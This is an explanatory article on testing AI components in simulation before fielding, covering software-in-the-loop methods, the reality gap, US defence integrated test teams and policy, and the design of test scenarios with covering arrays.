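# Testing an AI component inside its system before fielding: software-in-the-loop simulation and integrated test teams

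## What is tested, and what "in the loop" means

In software-in-the-loop simulation, engineers test a system's real software in a simulated environment, without any of the system's physical hardware. They use it for cars, aircraft and robots, and for systems with an AI component. An AI component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an object detector, a flight-control policy or a language-model agent. The aim is to learn how that part behaves with the rest of the system before anyone relies on it. Often a standing group of developers, testers and users, called an integrated test team, plans the tests and shares the data. Most of the written procedure comes from US defence testing, and most of the measured evidence comes from automated driving.

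### A detector in a braking system

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, an emergency-braking system for pedestrians built for a simulator rather than a real car. A radar tracks objects ahead, and software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep their present motion. When that time falls below four seconds, the system passes the latest camera image to the detector, a neural network trained to find pedestrians. If the detector finds one, a second network compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it looks unfamiliar. A few simple rules then check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in mid-air. A brake module applies full braking only if the detection passes both checks.

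Borg and colleagues tested the detector on 208,884 stored simulated images that they had set aside for an independent check. It reached an average precision of 0.994 out of a maximum of 1, a score that reflects both missed pedestrians and wrong detections. Within 50 metres, it missed pedestrians 0.18% of the time, and the limit was 7%.

They then ran the whole system through 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. In every run the detector recognised the pedestrian at the first possible frame and the system braked, but two runs still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, fast enough to cover that distance in 1.25 seconds. The car had barely slowed when it hit the pedestrian. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before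 the impact. The detector's score does not account for speed, distance or brakes, so even a perfect score would not have revealed either collision.

The parts around the detector also change the number of errors. The check for unfamiliar images was meant to stop the car from braking for cones and pyramids. On the images within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23, but it also rejected many correct detections, so missed pedestrians rose from 210 to 2,972. The system still met its limits, but testing the detector alone would have given the wrong figure for both kinds of error.

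Some errors also matter more than others. SMIRK's camera delivers ten frames per second, so at the system's top speed of 70 km/h the car travels almost 10 metres during five consecutive misses. Five misses scattered over a minute hardly matter. One of SMIRK's requirements therefore limits misses within any five consecutive frames. The type of error matters too. The driver can still brake when the system misses a pedestrian, but can do little when it brakes for nothing, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that standard detection scores count all errors alike. These scores also count a detected child as a false positive if the box around the child fits badly, although braking would be the right response.

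### Open loop and closed loop

The scores on stored images come from open-loop tests, in which the testers fix the inputs in advance. In a closed-loop test, the component's outputs affect its later inputs. If it makes the car brake, for example, the next camera frame is different from what it would have been without braking.

The difference grows with the number of decisions. Suppose that a driving planner, the software that chooses the car's path, drifts ten centimetres from a recorded human path. In an open-loop test, its score drops slightly and it receives the next recorded frame regardless. In closed loop, it must continue from the drifted position, which may be less like its training data, and the next error may be larger. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, call this a snowball effect and treat it as a possible but unproven explanation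 for disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds others. Open-loop scores often penalise a safe manoeuvre because the human driver chose a different one. Recorded road users do not react to the car. The controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking is used only in closed loop.

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) found in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* that open-loop tests of self-driving networks missed many safety violations that closed-loop tests exposed. But large open-loop errors always led to severe violations in closed loop. A bad open-loop result is therefore much more informative than a good one.

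Wang and colleagues gathered published results for planners tested on both open-loop and closed-loop benchmarks. The older open-loop measure is the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. If it predicted driving quality perfectly, its rank correlation with the closed-loop score would be −1. Across seven planners they report −0.36, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the scores they list give a correlation closer to −0.14. The planner with the smallest distance had the second-worst closed-loop score. They also cite an earlier result in which a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best open-loop scores on a common dataset.

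A newer open-loop score does better. It takes the form

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Because the first two terms multiply the rest, one crash can reduce the score to zero. Over eight planners its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90. Even so, the planner with the best safety values came third in open loop and fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly carries a penalty. Eight planners are few, and the closed-loop benchmark is itself a simulation, so the figure says nothing directly about real roads.

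In a narrower comparison of 20 training snapshots of a single planner, however, *iPad* (2025) reports that those with better open-loop collision scores drove worse in closed loop, perhaps because the replayed traffic did not react. Open-loop tests are still fast and repeatable. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, a self-driving company, that found a regular relation between open-loop loss and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but the relation did not hold between different designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one open-loop and one closed-loop test, which seems a sensible minimum.

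### Verification, validation and the way to fielding

In the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), verification assesses how well a system meets its specification, and validation assesses whether it meets the user's operational need in the most realistic environment achievable. For the braking system, checking the miss rate within 50 metres against the 7% limit is verification. Finding out whether the system protects pedestrians on country roads without creating new dangers for the driver is validation. Machine-learning engineers use the term "validation data" differently, to mean examples on which they tune a model during training.

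Developmental and operational tests serve these purposes. In a developmental test, testers look for faults and check the system against its specification while engineers are still building it. In an operational test, representative users work with the system under realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it does its job. In the US Air Force's traditional sequence, described in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a system that passes its operational test is cleared for fielding, meaning real use, and one that fails goes back to developmental testing. The National Academies consider this strict separation between the two kinds of test unsuitable for AI because developers keep retraining it. Integrated test teams are one response. Simulation can support both kinds of test, but the Department of Defense guidebook treats it as a complement to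 live testing and warns against using it as a replacement.

### The ladder of tests

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, decides, acts and senses the result. Test stages differ in how much of that cycle is real. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a mapping study of 235 papers, gives the usual names for these stages.

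In a model-in-the-loop test, the driving logic and the environment are both computational models. To try out braking rules, for example, a designer might replace the braking system's detector with a formula that reports a pedestrian with a certain probability.

A software-in-the-loop test runs the actual detector and brake code, usually on an ordinary computer, while a simulator supplies camera images and radar returns and moves the simulated car. The SMIRK runs are tests of this kind.

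In a hardware-in-the-loop test, some of the system's real hardware, typically its computer, receives simulated inputs. This can reveal delays that don't appear on a desktop machine. SMIRK's detector needed at most 52 milliseconds per image, well within the 100 milliseconds available at ten frames per second. But that was measured on the computer used in the simulation, and a slower one in a car might not keep up.

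A vehicle-in-the-loop test adds the real car, which moves on a track or a test bench while its sensors receive simulated data. The car's brakes and motion are now physical, but the pedestrian is still simulated. In a mixed-reality test, the car's sensors detect the real road, and software inserts a simulated pedestrian into their live data. In a live test, everything is real, though a dummy may replace the pedestrian.

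Defence documents also classify simulations by whether the people in them are real or simulated. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated systems. In a constructive simulation, the people are simulated too.

In this field SIL, often written SiL, usually means software-in-the-loop, but the Department of Defense guidebook expands it as "system integration laboratory", a facility where engineers join a system's parts and test them together, often with real hardware. In industrial safety, SIL means safety integrity level, a grade for how dependable a safety function must be. The guidebook also uses HITL for "human in the loop", which readers can easily mistake for hardware-in-the-loop. A test plan should write out each abbreviated term at least once.

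### Six parts instead of one label

A test's name, even written out, does not specify which parts of the test are real. One hardware-in-the-loop rig may contain only the car's computer, and another may include a physical steering or brake unit. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore describe each set-up by six parts. The table shows these parts for the braking system in a common arrangement of four of the tests, though a particular rig may differ in any cell.

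| Part | In the braking example | Software-in-the-loop | Hardware-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Road, weather, light | Simulated | Simulated | Mostly simulated | Real |
| Actors | The pedestrian | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated, perhaps beside real ones |
| Perception | Camera images, radar returns | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated | Live data with simulated objects added |
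| Localization | The car's position and speed | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Actuation | Brakes, tyres, motion of the car | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Computer and control software | Detector, checks, brake module and the machine that runs them | Real software, ordinary computer | Real software, car's computer | Real software, car's computer | Real software, car's computer |

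Practice varied across the 235 papers in the mapping study. The most common arrangement, in which scene, sensing and control were all simulated, appeared in 48 papers. No other arrangement appeared in more than 12, and 37 arrangements appeared in one paper each.

In this scheme, "real" also covers recordings. If a team feeds the detector camera footage from last year's drive, perception counts as real even though no car moves, so Lambertenghi and colleagues record the source separately. Of 55 papers that compared their results with a reference that was real in scene, sensing and control, five used only recordings. A recording can support a claim about what the detector sees, but not about how the car would have behaved after braking, because the car's course in the recording is fixed.

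### The reality gap and its two errors

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated run and in the matching real run. It may arise in any of the six parts, for example in how a coat looks on camera, how a pedestrian hesitates or how a tyre grips. A test team mainly needs to know whether the difference changes the verdict, which it can do in two ways.

False confidence means that a simulated test passes where the real system fails. SMIRK may be an example. In every simulated run with a cone, cube or other simple shape in the car's path, the system correctly did not brake. But those scenes contain only scripted objects, and all the shapes share one simplified radar signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge both limits. A real country road has far more things the detector could mistake for a person, so the result may not hold there.

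A false alarm is the opposite case, where the simulated test fails but the real system passes. SMIRK's collision at almost full speed might be a false alarm if the simulated brakes took effect later than real brakes would, but nobody can tell from the simulated log whether it was.

A false alarm makes engineers look for a defect that exists only in the simulator, though they may discover the mistake as they search. With false confidence, they have no failure to investigate, so the real defect stays in the system as it moves toward fielding.

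A more realistic picture does not necessarily correct either error. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that reducing a visible discrepancy does not establish that simulated and physical tests will give the same verdict. They also distinguish the gap from simulator non-determinism, in which the same simulated scenario gives different results when repeated. That variation makes the gap harder to measure, since a single simulated run may not be typical. A team can measure the gap directly with paired runs, carrying out the same scenario once in simulation and once for real and comparing the outcomes. These comparisons also supply evidence for accreditation, the official decision that a simulation is good enough for one stated use.

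## Forming the integrated test team

To compare simulated runs with real ones, the developers who run the simulator, the testers who run the live trial and the users who know the job have to agree on scenarios in advance and share their results. In US defence programmes they do this in an integrated test team. The Department of the Air Force instruction *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2021), which governs testing in the US Air Force and Space Force, defines the team as a group of "empowered representatives" from several disciplines and organisations. Operational testers co-chair it with the programme manager, who is responsible for developing and buying the system. The team develops the overall test strategy and guides the plans for individual tests.

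The wider Department of Defense calls the same group a working-level integrated product team. The department-wide rules, which the Air Force reprints in its own instruction, make the chief developmental tester its chair. The Air Force treats the two bodies as equivalent despite this difference, so it helps for a new team to name its chair in its charter.

### Why developers and testers plan together

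When developmental testers finish before operational testers begin, faults that appear only with real users emerge when the design is nearly complete and changes are expensive. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Air Force testers faced inefficient test designs, defects discovered late and developmental tests that were never completed. Their proposed remedies included setting an early point for forming an integrated test team and giving testers a seat on the panels that choose the contractor.

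In integrated testing, the organisations plan and carry out tests together and share the data, but each evaluates the data independently. For the emergency-braking system from the previous section, developmental testers could measure stopping distances at a test track while, on the same day, operational testers watched how ordinary drivers reacted to sudden braking. Both groups would use the same vehicle logs but draw their own conclusions. Frequent retraining of an AI component is another reason to work this way.

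### Which documents bind

The Air Force instruction, 99-103, is mandatory. It dates from December 2021, but an instruction with the same number goes back to 2004. Administrative changes in February 2025 moved the policy on operational testing to a department-wide document, Instruction 5000.98. Edwards Air Force Base's *Deficiency Reporting* (2026), a local instruction dated 22 July 2026, implements 99-103, so the Air Force was still using it then.

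The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, is also binding. It sets out who does what in operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The evidence that it remains in force is indirect. An instruction issued under the department's newer name, Department of War, still requires testing under 5000.98 and two related manuals.

Manual 5000.101 concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers a pedestrian detector trained on labelled images, but not a language-model agent or a flight-control policy that learned by trial and error in a simulator. Teams testing the excluded systems can still use the manual's division of work, though the manual does not require them to.

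The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) is advisory. In DevSecOps, developers, security specialists and operators release software in small, frequent steps. The guidebook still appears in the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026.

### Who joins, and when

The programme manager sets up the team early in the programme. Its members come from engineering, developmental and operational testing, the future users, maintenance, intelligence and the bodies that must certify the system. For weapons and military vehicles, they also include live-fire testers, who examine how well a system withstands attack or how much damage it does. In the Air Force, the team may work on two levels, with colonels and civilians of similar rank representing the main organisations and working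 groups doing the detailed planning.

The lead developmental test organisation serves the programme manager as a customer but is normally outside the programme office. The Department of the Air Force allows exceptions for some low-risk programmes and for space systems, which few organisations are qualified to test. The operational test agency is also outside the office and is more independent, because it reports directly to the head of its military service.

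The testers' first job is to help with the requirements. "Reliably detects pedestrians" is too vague to test, so the requirement for a car might instead be that its detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The Department of Defense recommends in its DevSecOps guidebook that government testers take part while requirements are still changing, so that each one is measurable and achievable.

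The next step is the contract, which matters more when the system has an AI component. Testers can run a finished model without the developer's help, but they can't tell from the model alone which images it was trained on. The Department of Defense therefore has testers work with the programme manager, before the contract is settled, on terms that give them access to the training and validation data, the model's structure and trained parameters, the training methods and the developer's computing environment. The access must be detailed enough for testers to check the developer's results. If the programme asks for it only after signing, the contractor can refuse or charge for it, and no rivals are bidding by then.

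GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended in a report that test policy require tester involvement in acquisition strategies, continuing user input and repeated testing with digital twins, which are computer models kept in step with the real system. The Department of Defense agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

### What the team writes

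The integrated test team's main product is a test and evaluation master plan or, for some kinds of programme, a shorter test strategy. The plan sets out the objectives, measures, schedule, funding, and start and finish conditions for every phase. It must also list the known limits of the tests.

The plan centres on a table that links decisions to evidence. The programme manager lists each major decision, what people already know about the system, what they still need to know and by when. For the braking system, one row might cover the decision to move from the simulator to a test track. Before making it, the team might want the detector's miss rate within 50 metres, the results of the collision scenarios and a comparison of simulated and real brake delays. The chief developmental tester then identifies the data needed to show that the system meets its technical requirements, and the operational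 test agency identifies the data needed to show that it does its job. When both need the same data, they can get it from one test.

The Department of Defense adds several documents for an AI component. A model card describes the model's purpose, performance and limits. A data card does the same for a dataset, including who collected it and how. The plan must also describe how testers will build and maintain their test data, judge how well people and the machine work together, and notice changes after fielding that require new tests.

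Because software changes too often for a plan written once, the DevSecOps guidebook gives the software integrated test team a part in defining the minimum viable product (the first version complete enough to try out) and the first release good enough to field. The team also helps write testable criteria for that release. The Department of Defense also advises testers to agree with the project manager on what counts as "done" for each short development cycle. For a learned component, "done" could include passing the same closed-loop scenarios as the previous version, since retraining may fix one weakness and introduce another.

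### Control of the data and the simulator

Each Air Force programme must have a common test database. Testers attach a statement of validity and a contact's name to every batch of data, and they record the system's configuration and the test conditions. They mark contractor data as such, and they must verify the origin of any data they use in a final report. Developers, testers and users may all see the data their work requires. These rules are important in simulation because two log files can look identical even when they came from different versions of the brake model.

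Several parties share control of the simulator. The programme manager plans and pays for it, and the contractor often builds it. Under Manual 5000.101, operational testers work with the programme manager, the contractor and the integrated test team to track every version of the simulator's hardware and software. If the results will support an operational evaluation, the operational test organisation must also accredit the simulator. The contract determines who owns the code and who may change it, and therefore whether testers can add a scenario without asking the supplier.

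### Stopping a test and settling disagreements

The Department of the Air Force requires each operational test plan to include the criteria for routine changes, such as halts and weather delays. The test director may alter an event already under way. For programmes under the Pentagon's oversight, the director normally needs the central test office's agreement before changing later events, but may make the change and report it afterwards if nobody there can be reached in time.

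A software-in-the-loop test needs a rule for stopping, though a team may forget to write one because no one is in danger. If an engineer corrects the simulated radar halfway through 1,000 runs, the first 500 and the last 500 no longer test the same thing, and somebody must have the authority to halt the series and start again. The charter is a sensible place to name that person.

Members who disagree with a draft test plan have 30 days to object in writing, and must either propose an alternative or formally refuse to agree. If the dispute concerns a fundamental part of the developmental test plan, an under secretary or the head of a military department can take it to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but this does not pause the programme.

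Disagreements over whether a fault is serious are more common. The programme office must not close or downgrade a tester's fault report without formally consulting the organisation that wrote it, and it must not close a report because money has run out. These rules do not guarantee a repair, and the Department of the Air Force acknowledges that some faults will remain after a system enters service and that the database of open reports may be the only record of them.

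### The roles an AI component adds

Manual 5000.101 requires the team to include experts in AI, learning models and the related data. In practice the work divides into four roles, though one person may fill more than one.

**Data custodian.** The programme manager and the testers jointly appoint a "trusted agent", as the Department of Defense calls the role, to help build and guard the test data. The department's manual divides the data into four sets. Developers use the training and validation sets to build the model. They share an ordinary test set with the testers, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep a fourth, independent test set to themselves. It must share no examples with the other three sets and must include unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones.

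Without a custodian, test data can leak into training even if nobody copies a file. A camera that delivers ten frames per second records almost the same scene in neighbouring frames, so if an engineer divides the frames at random, the test set ends up with near-copies of the training images. The custodian can prevent this by putting all the frames from each drive or simulated scenario in the same set.

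Scores can leak information too. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a detector, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on the same 400 images. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will on average be about 2.8 points too high, at nearly 93%, by chance. A developer who keeps that version and reports that score has used the test set for tuning. In practice, the versions would probably make many of the same mistakes, which would shrink the effect but not remove it.

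The **machine-learning engineer** knows how the model was built and what may have changed since the last test. Training the same design twice on the same data can produce two different models, and compressing a model to fit a smaller computer can change its behaviour. A team without this expertise may spend months testing a desktop version of the detector and then field an untested compressed version. Test plans under Manual 5000.101 must therefore state when and how often developers train the model, including during the test itself.

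**Statistician.** The Air Force tells its teams to consult a test-design specialist whenever they consider a design. The specialist helps to choose the test points and, where the team uses a standard hypothesis test, calculates its power, the chance that it will detect a fault of a given size. This step is easy to skip when a simulator can produce 10,000 runs overnight. But if the runs differ only in the colour of the pedestrian's coat, the team learns almost nothing about the effects of speed, rain or a child stopping halfway across, even though it may report a very small margin of error.

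**Simulation validator.** The validator compares the simulator with the real system and its surroundings for the team's intended use. The Air Force does not let one programme rely on another's accreditation, so each programme has to do this work anew. If a programme has a deadline and no validator, nobody may be responsible for checking whether a shortcut such as SMIRK's shared radar signature could hide a failure.

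### The dispute over independence

The closer testers work with developers, the sooner they learn where a system is weak. But they may also come to accept the developers' view of which situations are realistic and which failures are flukes. Combining integrated tests with training or military exercises involves a similar trade-off. It is efficient, but the Department of the Air Force reprints a department-wide warning that doing so "inherently increases the risk that a significant problem will not be discovered".

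The existing rules address the danger mainly by separating those who develop a system from those who evaluate it. For major programmes, integrated testing does not replace the initial operational test that federal law requires before full-rate production, and the evaluation may not be based on simulation alone. A contractor that helped to develop the system may not set the criteria for collecting or evaluating operational test data. On programmes under oversight, the contractor's employees may take part in the test only in the jobs they would do in combat. The Air Force applies these limits to all its programmes and also calls for regular reviews of the data by government staff alone.

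These measures work well against biased judgement. If a developer dismisses a collision as a simulator glitch, an independent evaluator can read the same log and disagree. But the measures offer much less protection against errors in a shared tool. The Department of Defense keeps the independent test set away from developers, yet it expects developers, operational testers and military trainers to use the same combined live and simulated environment throughout the system's life. Suppose this environment shows wet clothing as too bright, and developers also train the detector on its images. The detector will find pedestrians easily in every simulated storm, and evaluators who judge the logs honestly will still reach the wrong conclusion because the error is in the images.

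One remedy is for the government to own the simulator. Testers could then control its versions, inspect its code and add difficult scenarios without the supplier's permission. That would solve the access problem but might not remove blind spots, because a model trained in the government's simulator will learn that simulator's errors. A second simulator from a different builder offers a better check. Manual 5000.101 already recommends differential testing, in which testers compare similar programs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. A team could do the same with simulators, but it would have to pay for both, and the supplier may be the only one with good data on its own sensors. Two simulators can also share an error, so some live runs remain necessary.

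Evaluating shared data separately is cheaper and should be the minimum. It is less likely to be enough the more the team relies on simulation. If most of the evidence comes from one simulator, evaluating its output independently adds little, and the team should spend its money on a second source of evidence.

### The 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's test office

An integrated team also has an outside check in the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the testing of major US weapons and approves the operational test plans of programmes on its oversight list. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* reports that Congress created the office in 1983 after concerns that the military services were not testing their weapons adequately.

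On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that was redundant or not required by law. His memo, which DefenseScoop quotes, limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. The office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff at the time, according to a defence official. Hegseth also ended its contractor support within seven days, though The Washington Times (2025) reported that leaders could request a review for contractors they needed.

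Hegseth argued that an internal review had found duplicated work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that he put the savings at $300 million a year. His argument is somewhat persuasive for integrated teams, because their developmental and operational testers already plan together and another layer of approval can add months.

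Opponents replied that the services would again be judging their own weapons. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) said the cuts amounted to 74% of the staff and almost 80% of the budget, and Warren warned that service members would die as a result. In October, she and Representative Donald Norcross called the reduction "dangerous" and saw a risk to the oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

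The best evidence on the effects so far is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026. It found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. GAO's figures add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 that June and 45 in January 2026, so the department has restored some. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Even with the shorter list, there were almost four programmes for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with about three before the cuts.

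Much of this evidence comes from the people whose office was cut, and GAO did not count faults that testers missed as a result. Such faults may take years to appear in service. But when work stopped on a support contract, the office's access to test data was immediately disrupted, for about two months, because a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed the repository. An integrated test team can have the same problem on a smaller scale if a supplier hosts its shared database and the contract does not guarantee access after the work ends.

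GAO left Congress to consider whether the department needs its own data repository, and whether the law should also require the office to oversee faster acquisition programmes. Some staff feared that the services could use those programmes to avoid operational tests. By June 2026 the office was reviewing its own workload in response to questions from Congress. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) sent another letter following the GAO review.

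## Choosing scenarios, measures and the number of runs

Before running any tests, an integrated test team has to agree on the scenarios, the measurements and the results that will count as a pass. The team works these out from the mission need. For the emergency-braking system, the need might be to prevent collisions with pedestrians on country roads without startling drivers by braking unnecessarily.

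### From the need to a pass limit

The team starts by stating the operating conditions, which engineers of automated vehicles call the operational design domain. Unlike "country roads", the description "two-lane roads at up to 70 km/h, in daylight or dusk, in dry weather or rain, with a clean camera" is specific enough to test. It also makes clear that a failure in thick fog falls outside the requirement.

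The next step is to list the factors, meaning whatever varies within those conditions and might change the result. For military systems, the Department of Defense lists ten factors for weather alone, plus terrain, bystanders, adversaries and teammates. It estimates that the combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Fifteen factors with four settings each give about a billion combinations, and 20 give about a trillion. The department therefore advises testers to break the mission and the system into parts, and to list the inputs and outputs, before drawing up a table of runs.

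The team then chooses a system measure, which describes the outcome users care about. For the car, this could be the share of encounters that end in a collision, together with the number of needless emergency stops per 1,000 kilometres. Recording the smallest gap between car and pedestrian is also useful, because a car that stops ten centimetres short has only narrowly passed.

The detector needs its own measure, and simple mechanics can link that measure to collisions. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, and full braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second. The car needs 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop, so it can travel another 11 metres, or 0.79 seconds, before it must brake. At ten frames per second, the detector can miss the first seven frames and the car will still stop in time, but an eighth miss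 leads to a collision. At 19 metres per second, the car needs almost 26 metres to stop, so no detector can prevent the collision.

The detector's measure should therefore count consecutive misses, much as SMIRK's five-frame limit does. If a detector misses 7% of frames at random, the chance that it misses eight particular frames in a row is less than one in a billion. If it misses every frame of 7% of pedestrians, perhaps those in dark coats, its miss rate is still 7%, but seven in every 100 encounters end in a collision. A team can check how many consecutive misses cause a collision by deleting detections in simulation for one frame, then two, then three, until collisions begin.

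Developers who optimise the wrong component measure can make the system worse. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a hypothetical chemical-weapon detector whose maker earns a bonus for catching attacks. The maker therefore penalises missed attacks so heavily in training that false alarms increase, possibly until troops can't use the device. If the detector sampled the air once a minute and 1% of clean samples set it off, troops would have about 14 false alarms a day.

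The department suggests that developers train several trial models with different penalties for each kind of error, to see how many more false alarms come with each gain in detection. The model that best balances missed detections against false alarms may not suit the mission. Machine-learning engineers generally can't decide alone which errors are tolerable, so testers and users have to take part. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a think-tank report on military testing, recommends that the three groups keep revising the measures together, because a module's technical scores may not correlate with the system's performance in operation.

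A team has to stop revising its test plan before the runs that count. SMIRK, the simulated braking system described earlier, collided in two of its 25 pedestrian scenarios. A team could reasonably count both collisions as failures, or it could exclude any scenario in which no car could have stopped, which might make the result 23 passes out of 23. Either rule is defensible if the team adopts it in advance, but a team that chooses after seeing the collisions can pick the result it prefers. For the same reason, the team has to decide in advance how many runs to do, what counts as a collision and how to treat runs in which the simulator breaks down.

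### Designed experiments and covering arrays

Suppose the team chooses five factors: the car's speed, the pedestrian's distance, the pedestrian's walking speed, the light and the rain. Four levels, or settings, for each factor give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. The team might run them all overnight in a simulator, but not on a test track. With 15 factors at four levels each, a single computer completing one run per second would need 34 years to run every combination.

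In a designed experiment, testers choose a subset of the combinations that lets them estimate how each factor affects the result. They fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the outcome at settings they did not try. The method suits tests with a numerical result, such as stopping distance, and few factors. The US standards institute NIST (2016) points out that software often has many factors, that its tests usually have only two outcomes, pass or fail, and that a particular combination may send the program down another path.

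For such cases, testers use a covering array, a table of runs in which every combination of settings for any two factors appears at least once. Stronger versions do the same for any three or four factors. For five factors with four settings each, *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) gives a construction that covers every pair of settings in 16 runs. No smaller number is possible, since two factors alone have 16 combinations.

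The construction uses straight lines in an arithmetic with only four numbers. There are exactly 16 lines of the form y = a + bx, and each line becomes one run. The line's y-values at the four possible values of x set four of the factors, and its slope b sets the fifth. Two points determine a line, and so do one point and a slope, so any pair of settings of two different factors occurs in exactly one run.

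The array cuts the number of runs from 1,024 to 16, but it leaves most three-way combinations of settings untested. There are ten ways to choose three of the five factors, and each choice has 4³ = 64 combinations of settings, for a total of 640. Each run covers ten of these, so the 16 runs cover 160 and miss 480, or three quarters. If the car fails only when high speed, dusk and heavy rain occur together, the array has a one-in-four chance of including that combination. Covering every three-way combination takes 64 runs, and covering every four-way combination takes 256.

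A failure in a 16-run array also takes some work to explain, because the failed run contains ten pairs that appear in no other run. The team must change one setting at a time to find out which pair matters. But adding factors requires few extra runs. According to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019), a sixth factor at four levels raises the minimum to 19 runs and a seventh to 21, although seven factors have 16,384 combinations.

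Whether testing pairs or triples of factors is enough depends on how many factors must coincide to trigger a fault. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 in which one or two factors caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. All or nearly all involved at most six. NIST therefore considers pairs insufficient and recommends covering every combination of four to six factors, though it acknowledges that this may still miss some defects.

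Those studies examined conventional programs. Researchers have applied the method to neural networks, for example by sampling pairs of image disturbances, but *TestifAI* (2026) describes the rule about small combinations as an assumption of the method. The rule may not hold for a pedestrian detector, which receives many thousands of pixel values, whereas a conventional program may read a setting such as "heavy rain" directly. The five factors are the testers' summary of the scene, and the detector may react to something the summary leaves out.

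### Replayed logs, random sampling and search

Testers can also take scenarios from recorded drives. They read the positions, speeds and weather from a log and rebuild the scene in the simulator, or they feed the recorded images straight to the detector. Logs contain things that nobody would think to script, such as a pedestrian carrying a ladder. They also show roughly how often events occurred on the recorded routes, unless the team keeps only the interesting moments. But they contain few near-collisions, because human drivers usually avoid them, and nothing from unrecorded roads.

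A team can measure the coverage of its logs even though they will not form a covering array. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* (Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues) proposes counting how many of the possible pairs or triples of conditions an existing set of tests contains. The team might find, for example, that no recorded drive combines dusk with a running pedestrian. It can then script the missing cases.

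Random sampling lets a computer draw the settings. The Department of Defense recommends an automated version that varies both the surroundings, such as light and terrain, and the system's own condition, such as sensor noise or weak actuators. This version produces far more variety than people can script. The department cautions that choosing the ranges requires expert knowledge and that a careless choice can bias the results.

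How often each setting comes up matters as much as the range of settings. If the computer draws all four rain levels equally often, a quarter of the runs will take place in a downpour, which may be reasonable for exposing faults but does not match the weather in most countries. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that a test set for an AI system must include the important inputs in proportion to their frequency in use, and that without information about those frequencies, the results of combinatorial testing are statistically invalid. That criticism applies to any failure rate calculated from a covering array, but not to the array's original purpose of exposing faults with few runs.

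A search for failures uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. The computer might begin with 100 random scenarios, keep the ten with the smallest gap between car and pedestrian, change each slightly and repeat. The smallest gap may shrink from six metres to two, then to 40 centimetres, until the car hits the pedestrian. The search needs a graded measure, such as this distance, because a pass/fail result doesn't show how close a passing run came to failure. Related tools look for boundaries, where a small change in the settings produces a large change in the outcome.

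Searches are good at finding failures, including those caused by flaws in the simulator. A search that looks only for collisions may find ones that depend on simulated pedestrians running at 15 metres per second, or on the simulated radar failing at one particular angle. The team has to limit the search to plausible scenarios and examine the results before asking the developers for repairs.

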